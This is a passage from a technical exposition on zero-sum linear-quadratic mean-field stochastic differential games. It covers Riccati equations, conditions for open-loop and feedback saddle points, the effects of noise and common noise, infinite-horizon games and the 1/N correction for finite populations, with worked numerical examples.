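$$a\Big(u+\frac{c}{a}v\Big)^2-\Big(b+\frac{c^2}{a}\Big)v^2,$$

and the terms that are linear in $u$ and $v$ shift the centres of the two squares. If Player 2 uses the rule that makes the second square vanish, only a positive square remains, so the payoff is at least $V$. Completing the square in $v$ first leaves $(a+c^2/b)u^2$, and the same argument shows that Player 1 can hold the payoff to at most $V$. Each order of completion proves one half of the saddle-point inequality.

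If only one order is available, the equations still solve a different game, in which a leader announces a whole plan and a follower replies to it. Aberkane and Dragan (2023) study this game in *An Addendum to the Problem of Zero-Sum LQ Stochastic Mean-Field Dynamic Games*. When Player 2 leads, the same pair of Riccati equations gives the solution, but the only sign conditions are $a>0$ and $b+c^2/a>0$. So $b$ may be negative, which would mean that Player 2 is rewarded for its own effort, as long as Player 1's reply makes large values of $v$ unprofitable.

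In the zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, so a single pair of matrices, $P$ and $\Pi$, is enough for both. Miller and Pham (2018), in *Linear-Quadratic McKean-Vlasov Stochastic Differential Games*, allow $n$ players, each with its own cost. Each player then needs its own pair, one matrix for the deviation and one for the mean, to describe its best response to the others. A further system of equations makes these responses consistent, and Miller and Pham knew of no general theory guaranteeing that it has a solution.

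### Noise that the players create

In the scalar game, the two Riccati equations are uncoupled. In the matrix form, $P$ appears throughout the equation for $\Pi$ because a control applied to the whole population can affect its spread, even though the mean itself has no noise.

Add to the scalar state equation a term $(D_1u+\bar D_1\mathbb E[u])\,dW'$, where $W'$ is another Brownian motion, private to each agent and independent of $W$. When Player 1 acts, it now also shakes the agents. Taking expectations removes this term, so the equation for $z$ does not change. The deviation, however, receives the shock

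$$\big(D_1\tilde u+(D_1+\bar D_1)\bar u\big)dW'.$$

Its expected square is $D_1^2\,\mathbb E[\tilde u^2]+(D_1+\bar D_1)^2\bar u^2$, again without a cross term, because $\tilde u$ averages to zero. Variance in the deviation costs Player 1 an amount $P$ per unit, so Itô's formula adds $P$ times this expression to the payoff. The part with $\bar u^2$ belongs to the game over the mean, where it raises the weight on Player 1's effort from $R_1$ to

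$$R_1+(D_1+\bar D_1)^2P.$$

The matrix $\hat R+\hat D^\top P\hat D$ represents the same effect in the general case. Similarly, if the shocks grow with the mean, the term $\hat C^\top P\hat C$ penalizes the spread that a large mean produces.

Sun and colleagues use this structure to solve the game in two stages. They first find $P$, then write down a deterministic game for the mean, with $P$ in its payoff, and $\Pi$ is the Riccati solution of that game. The dependence is one-way because the spread of the crowd does not influence its mean.

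In the worked example, set $D_1=0$ and $\bar D_1=1$, so that only Player 1's average order shakes the agents. The equation for $P$ stays as it was, and

$$\frac{d\Pi}{ds}=1+\Big(2.25-\frac{1}{1+P}\Big)\Pi^2.$$

Solving this numerically gives $\Pi(0)\approx2.585$ instead of 1.839, and the value rises from 2.286 to about 3.03. Player 1 must now weigh each common order against the disorder it causes, and Player 2 benefits from this caution.

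When Player 2 creates the noise, the resulting spread benefits Player 2, so the weight on its effort falls from $R_2$ to $R_2-(D_2+\bar D_2)^2P$. If $P$ is large enough to make this weight negative, Player 2 can keep gaining from the noise alone by giving larger and larger orders, and the square has the wrong sign.

The independence of $W'$ from $W$ also simplifies the solution. If the same Brownian motion drove both the constant noise and the noise from the orders, the expected square would contain $2\sigma(D_1+\bar D_1)\bar u$, which is linear in $\bar u$. The value would then need a linear term in $z$, and the strategies would need a constant term. Miller and Pham include such terms and find them by solving additional linear equations after the Riccati equations for $P$ and $\Pi$.

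### Common noise

If a common shock $\sigma_0\,dB$ also hits all agents, the mean stays random, and $z$ has to become the conditional mean

$$z_t=\mathbb E[X_t\mid B_s,\ s\le t],$$

as in Miller and Pham's extension to common noise. The averages of the controls become conditional too. Subtracting the equation for $z$ from the one for $X$ shows where each shock goes:

$$dz=\big((A+\bar A)z+B_1\bar u+(B_2+\bar B_2)\bar v\big)dt+\sigma_0\,dB,\qquad dy=\big(Ay+B_1\tilde u+B_2\tilde v\big)dt+\sigma\,dW.$$

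The deviation has conditional mean zero, so $\mathbb E[y_tz_t]=0$ and the payoff separates as before. The Riccati equations and the formulas for $u^*$ and $v^*$ do not change. Itô's formula now adds $\sigma_0^2\Pi$ in the game over the mean, and the value gains the term

$$\sigma_0^2\int_0^T\Pi(t)\,dt.$$

In the worked example with $\sigma_0=1$, this term is about 0.661, whereas private noise of the same size contributes 0.448. Common noise contributes more because it moves the mean, and Player 2 amplifies that displacement. Player 1 can pull back an agent that a private shock moves away from the crowd.

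The players need different information, because they now have to follow the mean as it moves even if both play as expected.

If orders also affect the size of the common shock, the mean game weights the resulting variance by $\Pi$, not $P$. For example, adding a term $\bar u\,dB_2$, where $B_2$ is another common Brownian motion, raises the weight on Player 1's average order from $R_1$ to $R_1+\Pi$. The equation for $\Pi$ then has $\Pi$ in the denominator but does not involve $P$.

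### Constant gains over an infinite horizon

These gains change with time because the end of the game approaches. If the coefficients are constant and the game has no end date, one looks for constant matrices $P$ and $\Pi$, so $\dot P$ and $\dot\Pi$ drop out. *An Iterative Computational Framework for Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field ... Games* (Wang, 2026) studies the resulting pair of algebraic equations, which have the same structure as the differential equations, with $P$ in the equation for $\Pi$. Its model has no constant noise. Such noise would make the total payoff infinite unless future payoffs were discounted.

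An algebraic Riccati equation can have several solutions, but only one that keeps the state under control is useful. In the worked example without the constant noise, the equation for $P$ becomes $1-0.75\,P^2=0$, with roots $\pm1.155$. The positive root gives the drift $-0.866\,y$, so deviations die out, while the negative root gives $+0.866\,y$, which makes them grow. Wang calls a solution stabilising if it makes deviations die out. The equation for the mean becomes $1+1.25\,\Pi^2=0$, which has no real root. No constant gain solves the mean game, because Player 2 is the stronger player there and has unlimited time to use its advantage.

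## When does the linear-quadratic game have a saddle point?

In the worked example, $\Pi$ is a tangent, so it becomes infinite if the game lasts long enough. This could not happen if Player 1 acted alone. The equation for the mean would then be $d\Pi/ds = 1-\Pi^2$, whose quadratic term always slows growth. Also, $\Pi(0)z_0^2$ would be the lowest cost Player 1 can reach, which lies between zero and the finite cost of doing nothing, so $\Pi$ could not become infinite.

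With a maximiser in the game, Player 1's cost from doing nothing may be unbounded, which can remove that upper bound. In the Riccati equation, the coefficient of $-\Pi^2$ becomes $B_1^2/R_1-(B_2+\bar B_2)^2/R_2$, which can have either sign. For vector states it is a difference of two matrices, which can be positive in some directions and negative in others, so comparing the players' strengths is no longer enough to determine whether a solution exists.

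### Each player acting alone

Sun and colleagues approach the question without a Riccati equation. Since the state equation is linear, the state is a sum of three parts, which come from the starting point $x$, from Player 1's control $u$ and from Player 2's control $v$. The payoff is therefore a quadratic expression in the two controls:

$$J(x;u,v)=\langle M_{11}u,u\rangle+2\langle M_{12}v,u\rangle+\langle M_{22}v,v\rangle+2\langle K_1x,u\rangle+2\langle K_2x,v\rangle+\langle Ox,x\rangle.$$

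Here $\langle f,g\rangle=\mathbb E\int_0^T f\cdot g\,dt$ for controls $f$ and $g$, and each $M_{ij}$ is a linear map that acts on a whole control process.

Let $(u^*,v^*)$ be an open-loop saddle point, and let Player 1 switch to $u^*+\lambda h$. The payoff changes by

$$2\lambda\,\langle M_{11}u^*+M_{12}v^*+K_1x,\;h\rangle+\lambda^2\langle M_{11}h,h\rangle.$$

This must be nonnegative for every number $\lambda$ of either sign, so the first term has to vanish for every $h$ and the second must never be negative. The same argument with reversed signs applies to Player 2. Since $\langle M_{11}u,u\rangle=J(0;u,0)$, the second-order requirements are

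$$J(0;u,0)\ge0\ \text{ for all }u,\qquad J(0;0,v)\le0\ \text{ for all }v.$$

This convexity–concavity condition means that if the game starts at zero and one player stays idle, the other cannot profit. It does not involve the interaction term $M_{12}$, because a saddle point only requires that neither player can gain by deviating alone.

Sun shows that when concavity fails, the open-loop upper value is infinite from every starting point. In that case some $v$ gives $J(0;0,v)>0$, and Player 2 can scale it up by a factor $\lambda$ to gain an amount that grows like $\lambda^2$. From any other starting point, and against any fixed plan of Player 1, the remaining terms grow only like $\lambda$. When convexity fails, the open-loop lower value is $-\infty$.

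The condition is necessary but does not guarantee a saddle point. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with

$$dX=u\,dt+v\,dW,\qquad J=\mathbb E\Big[-X(1)^2+\int_0^1\big(u^2-\mathbb E[v]^2\big)dt\Big],\qquad X(0)=x.$$

Player 1 wants to end far from zero. Starting at zero with Player 2 idle, it cannot profit, because $(\int_0^1u\,dt)^2\le\int_0^1u^2\,dt$. A constant push $\lambda$ exactly breaks even. Player 2 can only lower the payoff when it acts alone, so both halves of the condition hold. But suppose $x\ne0$ and Player 1 pushes with constant force $\lambda$ away from zero. Then

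$$J=-x^2-2\lambda x-\mathbb E\int_0^1v^2\,dt-\int_0^1\mathbb E[v]^2\,dt,$$

which tends to $-\infty$ as $\lambda$ grows in the direction of $x$, whatever Player 2 does. A head start turns the break-even push into an unlimited profit. The game has a saddle point only for $x=0$, where both players do nothing.

### Room to spare

The break-even push is the source of the trouble. It disappears if the inequalities hold with a margin, that is, if some $\alpha>0$ satisfies

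$$J(0;u,0)\ge\alpha\|u\|^2,\qquad J(0;0,v)\le-\alpha\|v\|^2,\qquad \|u\|^2=\mathbb E\int_0^T|u|^2dt.$$

Sun and colleagues prove that this uniform condition gives exactly one open-loop saddle point from every starting point. The case where $u$ and $v$ are single numbers and the quadratic part is $au^2+2cuv-bv^2$, with $a,b\ge\alpha$, shows why. The first-order conditions are then two linear equations with determinant $-(ab+c^2)$, up to a constant factor. This is nonzero however large the interaction $c$ between the controls is, so the equations have exactly one solution.

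The uniform condition also guarantees that both Riccati equations have solutions on the whole horizon. The solution $P$ is strongly regular, which means that for some $\delta>0$ and at all times

$$R_{11}+D_1^\top PD_1\ge\delta I,\qquad R_{22}+D_2^\top PD_2\le-\delta I.$$

These matrices are the weights on the quadratic terms in each player's own control, adjusted for how the noise that control creates affects the game's value. Strong regularity bounds both weights away from zero, with the minimizer's positive and the maximizer's negative.

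The proof traps $P$ between the solutions of two problems with one decision maker. Let $P_1$ be the Riccati solution when only Player 1 acts, and $P_2$ the solution when only Player 2 acts. Idleness is one of Player 2's options, so the value of the game cannot be lower than what Player 1 achieves alone. The same reasoning for Player 1 gives an upper bound, so

$$P_1(t)\le P(t)\le P_2(t).$$

The uniform condition makes $P_1$ and $P_2$ finite, so $P$, which lies between them, stays finite too. These two bounds also give the weights on the players' average orders the signs that the equation for $\Pi$ requires.

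The implication does not reverse. Sun gives an example without noise,

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=u+v,\qquad J=-2X(1)^2+\int_0^1\big(u^2-\tfrac23v^2\big)dt,$$

in which $P(t)=2/(t-2)$ is a strongly regular solution on all of $[0,1]$. But a constant push $u=\lambda$ from zero against an idle opponent gives $-2\lambda^2+\lambda^2=-\lambda^2$. Convexity fails, so no open-loop saddle point exists even though the Riccati equation has a perfectly good solution.

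### A test for the borderline cases

If the convexity–concavity condition holds without a margin, adding $\varepsilon\|u\|^2-\varepsilon\|v\|^2$ to the payoff creates one by penalizing both players' effort. The new game satisfies the uniform condition with $\alpha=\varepsilon$, and its unique saddle point $(u_\varepsilon,v_\varepsilon)$ follows from two Riccati equations. Sun and colleagues, who use this perturbation, prove that the original game has an open-loop saddle point at $x$ if and only if the pairs $(u_\varepsilon,v_\varepsilon)$ stay bounded as $\varepsilon\to0$. In that case the pairs converge to a saddle point of the original game.

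The proof in one direction rests on an estimate. If the original game has a saddle point, the perturbed one never has more energy:

$$\|u_\varepsilon\|^2+\|v_\varepsilon\|^2\le\|u^*\|^2+\|v^*\|^2.$$

Conversely, if the family is bounded, it has a limit point, and the saddle-point inequalities still hold in the limit, so the limit point is a saddle point of the original game. The estimate holds for every such saddle point, so if there are several, the procedure selects the one with the least energy.

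In the example above, the perturbed Riccati equations have the solution $P_\varepsilon=\Pi_\varepsilon=-(1+\varepsilon)/(t+\varepsilon)$. The saddle point is the constant control $u_\varepsilon=x/\varepsilon$ with $v_\varepsilon=0$. Unless $x=0$, $u_\varepsilon$ is unbounded as $\varepsilon\to0$, which confirms the direct calculation.

Penalising Player 2 alone strengthens concavity and leaves convexity as it was, so it might look harmless even when convexity has no margin either. A second example of Sun and colleagues shows that this can destroy a saddle point:

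$$\frac{dX}{dt}=t\,u+v,\qquad J=-X(1)^2+\int_0^1t^2u^2\,dt,\qquad X(0)=1.$$

Player 2 wants to end at zero and has no penalty on effort, while Player 1 wants to end far away. The pair $u=0$, $v=-1$ is a saddle point because Player 2 reaches zero exactly, and Player 1's gain from moving away from zero would at most offset the penalty on its effort.

The game loses its saddle point if we subtract $\varepsilon\int_0^1v^2dt$ from the payoff. With $w=tu$, Player 1 moves the final state by $\int_0^1w\,dt$ and adds $\int_0^1w^2dt$ to the payoff. Among the controls that move the state by $W$, the constant $w=W$ adds the least. This means $u=W/t$, which has infinite energy near $t=0$ unless $W=0$. It is therefore not admissible for nonzero $W$, although admissible controls can come arbitrarily close to its payoff. In the original game, Player 1's best $W$ is zero, and $u=0$ is admissible. With the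 penalty, Player 2 would leave the final state slightly short of zero, and Player 1's best $W$ is $\varepsilon$. The game still has a value, $-\varepsilon$, but no admissible control of Player 1 attains it.

Penalising both players repairs this. The saddle point of the perturbed game has

$$v_\varepsilon=-\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon^{3/2}\arctan(1/\sqrt\varepsilon)},$$

which tends to $-1$, while the energy of $u_\varepsilon$ is about $\frac{\pi}{4}\varepsilon^{3/2}$ and tends to zero. Any $v$ that integrates to $-1$ would also form a saddle point with $u=0$, and the constant $-1$ is the one with the least energy.

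With noise, a game can have finite lower and upper values but no open-loop value. Sun considers $dX=\sqrt t\,u\,dt+t\,v\,dW$ with payoff $\mathbb E[X(1)^2+\int_0^1(2tuv-t^2v^2)dt]$. If Player 1 announces any plan other than $u=0$, Player 2 can make the payoff arbitrarily large by replying with a large multiple of that plan. Player 1 therefore chooses $u=0$, and the upper value is $x^2$, where $x$ is the initial state. If Player 2 has to announce first, Player 1 can steer the mean to zero without a net increase in the other terms of the payoff, so the lower value is 0. This gap cannot occur in games without noise and with definite weights on both controls, where finite lower and upper values from every starting time and state imply an open-loop saddle point.

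### Plans and rules

The conditions so far are for open-loop saddle points, where the players fix their plans in advance. Sun and Yong (2018), in *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, also study closed-loop saddle points, for games without mean-field terms. In a closed-loop saddle point, each player chooses a feedback rule that does not depend on the starting point, and neither can gain by switching to any other control while the opponent keeps applying its rule to the resulting state. In an open-loop saddle point, the opponent's actions stay the same even if the switch changes the state.

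With a single decision maker, carrying out an optimal rule always produces an optimal plan. In a game this can fail, as an example of Sun and Yong shows. Apart from a factor ½ in the payoff, it is

$$dX=(u-v)(dt+dW),\qquad J=\mathbb E\Big[X(1)^2+\int_0^1(u^2-v^2)dt\Big].$$

The Riccati equation has the constant solution $P=1$, and both players choose the action $-X$. Their actions cancel, so the state never moves and the payoff is $x^2$. If Player 1 keeps choosing $-X$, the payoff is $x^2$ whatever Player 2 does, because the weight on Player 2's deviations, $-1+P$, is zero.

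If Player 1 instead announces a plan $u$, Player 2 can respond with $v=u-\lambda$ for any constant $\lambda$. The final state is then $x+\lambda+\lambda W(1)$, whose expected square is $(x+\lambda)^2+\lambda^2$, and the control terms add $-\lambda^2$ plus a term linear in $\lambda$. The payoff grows like $\lambda^2$, so the open-loop upper value is infinite.

Sun and Yong prove that a closed-loop saddle point exists if and only if the Riccati equation has a regular solution. Regularity is weaker than strong regularity, since the weights on the two players' squares only need the right signs and may be zero. If a weight is zero, the matching first-order condition must still be solvable, and the resulting gains must be square-integrable. In an example with one decision maker, the equation has the solution $P(t)=t^2$, but the gain $-2/t$ is not square-integrable near $t=0$, so no optimal rule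 exists.

An open-loop saddle point can also exist without a closed-loop one. In the game where Player 2 steers to zero with no penalty on its effort, the plans $u=0$, $v=-x$ form a saddle point for every starting point $x$. Without that penalty, a regular solution would have to satisfy $P=0$, which contradicts the terminal condition $P(1)=-1$. A linear rule with square-integrable gain shrinks the distance between two paths by only a finite factor, so no single such rule can bring every starting point exactly to zero by time 1.

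### Two thresholds in the worked example

The worked example shows how much the two kinds of saddle point can differ. If the horizon $T$ varies and the other data stay fixed, the mean follows $dz/dt=\bar u+1.5\,\bar v$ and its part of the payoff is $\int_0^T(z^2+\bar u^2-\bar v^2)dt$. Convexity holds with $\alpha=1$ for every $T$. The constant noise adds only linear and constant terms to the payoff, so it does not affect concavity either.

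To test concavity, start the mean at zero, keep Player 1 idle, and let Player 2 push with $\bar v=c\cos\theta t$, where $\theta=\pi/(2T)$. Then $z=(1.5\,c/\theta)\sin\theta t$, and the payoff is

$$\frac{c^2T}{2}\Big(\frac{2.25}{\theta^2}-1\Big).$$

This is positive when $\theta<1.5$, or $T>\pi/3\approx1.047$. No other push with the same energy does better, because among all paths that start at zero with a given $\int_0^T(dz/dt)^2dt$, the quarter wave $\sin\theta t$ has the largest $\int_0^Tz^2dt$. So concavity holds exactly when $T\le\pi/3$.

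Now let Player 1 learn the whole push in advance and reply as well as possible. The best reply is $\bar u=-\frac{1.5\,c}{1+\theta^2}\cos\theta t$, and the payoff becomes

$$\frac{c^2T}{2}\Big(\frac{2.25}{1+\theta^2}-1\Big).$$

Player 1's reply changes $\theta^2$ to $1+\theta^2$, so the payoff is positive only when $\theta^2<1.25$, or equivalently $T>\pi/(2\sqrt{1.25})\approx1.405$. This threshold is also the escape time of the Riccati equation, since $\Pi=\tan(1.118\,s)/1.118$ becomes infinite when $1.118\,s=\pi/2$. On a longer horizon, Player 2 can secure an arbitrarily large payoff even if it has to announce its plan first, so no strategy helps Player 1.

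Between the two thresholds, the Riccati equations have solutions, and completing the square shows that the feedback rules $u^*$ and $v^*$ form a saddle point. No open-loop saddle point exists because concavity fails. The table gives the open-loop values for three horizons, with every agent starting at 1 and private noise of size 1.

| Horizon $T$ | Open-loop lower value | Open-loop upper value | Saddle point |
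|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.286 | 2.286 | In plans and in feedback rules |
| 1.2 | 4.453 | infinite | In feedback rules only |
| 1.5 | infinite | infinite | None |

For $T=1.2$, Player 2 can safely announce its equilibrium plan. Player 1's problem is convex, so its best reply is the equilibrium one and the payoff is 4.453. Player 1 cannot safely announce any fixed plan. If it commits to the controls that its rule $\bar u=-\Pi z$ would produce in equilibrium, Player 2 can add $c\cos\theta t$ to its own plan and raise the payoff by $0.188\,c^2$. The addition moves the mean away from zero, and Player 1's controls do not change in response. If Player 1 follows the rule itself, it pushes back harder as the mean moves away, and the same deviation cannot raise the payoff.

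The open-loop chase in the first section also failed because one side could exploit the other's whole future path. For $T>\pi/3$, Player 1 has to keep observing the mean even without common noise, because its ability to react deters Player 2 from deviating.

The bounds $P_1\le P\le P_2$, applied to the mean game, show where the open-loop theory stops applying. The lower bound, from Player 1 alone, is $\tanh s$, and the upper bound, from Player 2 alone, is $\tan(1.5s)/1.5$. At $s=1$ these are 0.762 and 9.40, $\Pi$ is 1.839, and the uniform condition holds with $\alpha=1-9/\pi^2\approx0.088$. At $s=\pi/3$ the upper bound becomes infinite, while $\Pi$ is about 2.12. When the horizon is exactly $\pi/3$, the margin $\alpha$ is zero, but the plans that the feedback rules produce still satisfy the first-order conditions, so an open-loop saddle point exists without the uniform condition.

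Player 1 is the stronger player in the game over deviations from the mean, and $P$ exists for every horizon. A fixed plan still fails there once $T>\pi$, because the test for concavity ignores Player 1's strength. In general, with $A+\bar A=0$, $q=Q+\bar Q>0$, $r_1=B_1^2/R_1$ and $r_2=(B_2+\bar B_2)^2/R_2$, the mean game has an open-loop saddle point for

$$T\le\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt{q\,r_2}}$$

and a feedback saddle point for $T<\pi/(2\sqrt{q(r_2-r_1)})$, or for every $T$ if $r_1\ge r_2$.

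Noise can also produce thresholds. Suppose that in the example Player 2's average order no longer moves the mean ($\bar B_2=-0.5$) but adds noise to each agent's state through a term $\mathbb E[v]\,dW'$. The weight on Player 2's average order is then $1-P$, which turns negative once $P=\tanh(0.866s)/0.866$ passes 1, at $s\approx1.52$. On longer horizons Player 2 can profit without limit by spreading the agents out. If Player 1 uses a fixed plan, Player 2 can also amplify this spread without opposition, so each unit of variance is worth $2\tan(s/2)$ instead of $P$. That value reaches 1 sooner, at $s\approx0.93$.

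### Games without an end date

On an infinite horizon, the payoff makes sense only if the state decays to zero. Li, Shi and Yong (2021), in *Mean-Field Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in an Infinite Horizon*, therefore admit only pairs of controls for which $\mathbb E\int_0^\infty|X|^2dt$ is finite. They characterise both open-loop and closed-loop saddle points through two coupled algebraic Riccati equations, which must have a stabilising solution, one whose gains make the state decay to zero.

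As the previous section showed, the worked example has no such solution for the mean, but it gains one if the agents return to zero quickly enough on their own. Set $A=-a$ with $a>0$, and leave out the constant noise. If Player 2 holds a steady push $\bar v$ and Player 1 is idle, the mean settles at $1.5\,\bar v/a$, and Player 2's payoff per unit of time is $(2.25/a^2-1)\bar v^2$. This is positive when $a<1.5$, so an open-loop saddle point requires $a\ge1.5$. If Player 1 responds with its best steady counter-push, Player 2's payoff is $(2.25/(1+a^2)-1)\bar v^2$, which is positive only when $a<\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.118$.

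The algebraic equation $1-2a\Pi+1.25\,\Pi^2=0$ gives the same number, since it has real roots only if $a^2\ge1.25$. When $a^2>1.25$, the smaller root stabilises the mean, which then has drift $-\sqrt{a^2-1.25}\;z$. For $a=1.2$ this root is about 0.611, and the mean decays at rate 0.436. The larger root, about 1.309, would make the mean grow at that rate. So for $a$ between 1.118 and 1.5 the game has a saddle point in feedback rules but none in plans.

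Li and colleagues also prove that if an open-loop saddle point can be written in feedback form and a closed-loop saddle point exists, the closed-loop rules produce the same plans as the open-loop saddle point. This can fail when the game is not zero-sum.

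## How close is the linear-quadratic limit to the game with N agents?

With $N$ agents the average state keeps fluctuating, which the limiting game leaves out. In the linear-quadratic game this effect can be calculated exactly, because the split into a mean and deviations from it works for any number of agents. The formulas and numbers in the worked example below are illustrative calculations, unless the text names a paper as their source.

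### The exact value

Let the agents follow

$$dX^i = \big(AX^i+\bar A\,m^N+B_1u^i+B_2v^i+\bar B_2\bar v\big)dt+\sigma\,dW^i,$$

where $m^N$, $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are averages over the $N$ agents, and let the payoff be the average of the agents' payoffs. Both players see all $N$ states. With $y^i=X^i-m^N$, $\tilde u^i=u^i-\bar u$ and $\tilde v^i=v^i-\bar v$, the equations become

$$dm^N=\big((A+\bar A)m^N+B_1\bar u+(B_2+\bar B_2)\bar v\big)dt+\sigma\,d\bar W,$$

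$$dy^i=\big(Ay^i+B_1\tilde u^i+B_2\tilde v^i\big)dt+\sigma\,d(W^i-\bar W).$$

Here $\bar W$ is the average of the $N$ Brownian motions. Its variance at time $t$ is $t/N$, and that of $W^i-\bar W$ is $(1-\frac1N)t$. Apart from the noise, these are the equations of the limiting game. The deviations $y^i$ add up to exactly zero, so the cross terms drop out of the average payoff without any appeal to the law of large numbers. Completing the squares with the same functions $P$ and $\Pi$ as before then gives a saddle point:

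$$u^i=-\frac{B_1}{R_1}\big(Py^i+\Pi m^N\big),\qquad v^i=\frac1{R_2}\big(B_2Py^i+(B_2+\bar B_2)\Pi m^N\big).$$

Neither the gains nor the escape time depends on $N$. The players may use all $N$ states, but each agent's order depends only on its own state and the empirical mean.

Only the constant term in the value changes. The noise now adds $\sigma^2\Pi/N$ per unit of time through the mean and $\sigma^2(1-\frac1N)P$ through the deviations. If the starting states are independent with the same distribution, the empirical mean at time 0 also has variance $\mathrm{Var}(x_0)/N$. Collecting terms gives

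$$V^N-V=\frac1N\Big[\big(\Pi(0)-P(0)\big)\mathrm{Var}(x_0)+\sigma^2\int_0^T(\Pi-P)\,dt\Big].$$

Common noise affects only the mean and contributes the same amount to $V^N$ and $V$, so it does not appear in the difference.

The same split underlies published exact results. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2016) treats a single cooperating team in discrete time, made up of $K$ groups of interchangeable agents. Each agent sees its own state and the groups' empirical means. A linear rule is optimal, although in other linear-quadratic problems whose decision makers hold different information, a nonlinear rule can beat every linear one. The optimal rule is determined by $K+1$ Riccati equations whose dimensions do not depend on the number of agents. The noise need not be Gaussian or independent across agents. If each pair of agents has shocks with correlation $\rho$, the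 variance of the mean's noise is $\rho+(1-\rho)/N$ times that of a single agent, and the $\rho$ term acts like common noise.

In Arabneydi and Mahajan's solution, all agents in a group follow the same rule, which is a feature of linear-quadratic problems. The paper gives an example of two interchangeable agents who each choose 1 or 2 and pay a penalty if they choose alike. Under any shared rule they will sometimes choose alike, but telling one to choose 1 and the other to choose 2 avoids the penalty.

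*MinMax Mean-Field Team Approach for a Leader-Follower Network* (Baharloo, Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2020) adds an adversary. A leader and $n$ followers try to stay together while the adversary disturbs each of them separately, with a penalty of $\gamma^2$ times the squared disturbance. The game has a unique feedback saddle point for every $n$ if $\gamma^2$ exceeds all eigenvalues of two sequences of matrices that solve Riccati equations. This condition makes the payoff strictly concave in the disturbances.

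### How large the correction is

In the worked example all agents start at 1, so only the integral matters. It is about 0.214 for $T=1$, so the value is 2.288 with 100 agents and 2.286 in the limit. For $T=1.3$ the integral is about 1.006. It grows because $\Pi$ becomes infinite at $T\approx1.405$ while $P$ stays below 1.155, but it grows only logarithmically as $T$ approaches 1.405, more slowly than the value. If the starting points are random, the factor $\Pi(0)-P(0)$ also matters, and it grows as fast as the value. With $\mathrm{Var}(x_0)=1$, the whole correction is about $1.24/N$ for $T=1$ and $7.66/N$ for $T=1.3$.

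The correction is positive here because Player 2 has a strong influence on the mean, so fluctuations of the mean favour Player 2. With other coefficients it can be zero or negative. If the agents do not interact, then $\Pi=P$ and the correction is zero. If the state payoff is $Q$ times the variance of the crowd, then $\Pi=0$ and $V^N=(1-\frac1N)V$. The same factor $1-\frac1N$ relates the expected variance of $N$ independent samples around their own mean to the true variance.

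The discounted game of Carmona and colleagues allows the same calculation, although they use the version with $N$ agents only to motivate the limit. If $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma$ are the covariance matrices of an agent's private starting state and private shocks, and $P$ and $\Pi$ are the stationary Riccati solutions, then

$$V^N-V=\frac1N\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[(\Pi-P)\Big(\Sigma_0+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Sigma\Big)\Big].$$

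A discount factor close to 1 therefore calls for a larger population, just as a long horizon does.

### When orders create noise

The gains stop being independent of $N$ when the players' orders affect the size of the shocks. Add the term $(D_1u^i+\bar D_1\bar u)\,dW'^i$ to each agent's equation, with $W'^i$ private and independent of $W^i$. The average squared shock per agent is then

$$S=D_1^2\,\frac1N\sum_i(\tilde u^i)^2+(D_1+\bar D_1)^2\,\bar u^2.$$

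In the limit all of $S$ turns into spread, which costs Player 1 $P$ per unit. With $N$ agents a share $1/N$ of it moves the mean instead and costs $\Pi$ per unit. The total is

$$\Big(P+\frac{\Pi-P}{N}\Big)S,$$

so the expression in brackets replaces $P$ in the weights on Player 1's orders. If $D_1\neq0$, the equation for $P$ now contains $\Pi$, and one has to solve the two equations together instead of one after the other.

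In the earlier case $D_1=0$, $\bar D_1=1$, Player 1's average order adds noise to the agents' states. For large $N$, a numerical solution gives $\Pi(0)\approx2.585+0.56/N$ and a value of about $3.03+0.86/N$. Player 1's initial gain on the mean is about $1.43-1.1/N$. Player 1 gives smaller common orders in a small population because the noise they cause does not fully average out of the mean. Shocks that depend on the state have a similar effect. The infinite-horizon game of Wang allows shocks that depend on the state, both controls and their averages, so its constant gains would shift in the same way in a finite population.

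The solution of the $N$-player game typically differs from its limit by order $1/N$. *Linear quadratic mean field games* (Huang and Yang, 2021) studies $N$ selfish agents whose controls affect both their private noise and, through the average control, the common noise. After suitable rescaling, the Riccati equations for $N$ players are the limiting equations plus terms of order $1/N$. Huang and Yang show that, for large enough $N$, the $N$-player solution stays in a thin tube around the limiting solution, and the two then differ by order $1/N$ over the whole horizon. The argument needs a limiting solution that exists up to time $T$, and they prove that this condition is also necessary for the $N$-player solutions to stay suitably bounded as $N$ grows.

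The two-controller equations are a perturbation of the same kind. In the example the perturbation raises $\Pi$, so the escape time is earlier for a small population than in the limit. If the horizon is just short of the limiting escape time, the game with few agents may have no saddle point even though the limiting game has one.

### A mean computed in advance

The exact strategies require someone to measure the empirical mean and broadcast it. The limiting theory suggests a cheaper rule without common noise. Both players compute the limiting mean $z_t$ before the game and tell every agent to use it:

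$$u^i=-\frac{B_1}{R_1}\big(P(X^i-z)+\Pi z\big),\qquad v^i=\frac1{R_2}\big(B_2P(X^i-z)+(B_2+\bar B_2)\Pi z\big).$$

Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Mean Field Linear Quadratic Control; Uniform Stabilization and Social Optimality*, use this substitution for a cooperating population. They first find the exact optimum, in which each agent applies the gain $-R^{-1}B^\top P$ to its own state and $-R^{-1}B^\top(\Pi-P)$ to the empirical mean. They then replace the empirical mean with the solution of an ordinary differential equation.

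Let $e=m^N-z$ be the error in the precomputed mean. The agents still respond to $e$, because it is part of their own state, but with the gains that belong to $P$ instead of those that belong to $\Pi$. The deviations $y^i$ evolve exactly as before. If both sides follow the rule, the squares in the mean game no longer vanish, and the payoff differs from the exact value by

$$J-V^N=\mathbb E\int_0^T\Big[\frac{B_1^2}{R_1}(\Pi-P)^2-\frac{1}{R_2}\big((B_2+\bar B_2)\Pi-B_2P\big)^2\Big]e^2\,dt.$$

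The error obeys a linear equation driven by $\sigma\,d\bar W$. Its mean is zero and its mean square is of order $1/N$, so the payoff changes by order $1/N$. In the worked example with $T=1$, the change is about $-0.148/N$. It is negative because Player 2's best strategy amplifies displacements of the mean, so Player 2 loses more than Player 1 by not seeing them.

For one team without an opponent, Arabneydi and Mahajan prove that the loss is of order $T/n$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group whose mean the agents do not observe. They also express the loss exactly through a Lyapunov equation, which is a Riccati equation without the quadratic term. The change is always a loss for a team, but in a zero-sum game one side gains what the other loses.

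### When the whole opposing side deviates

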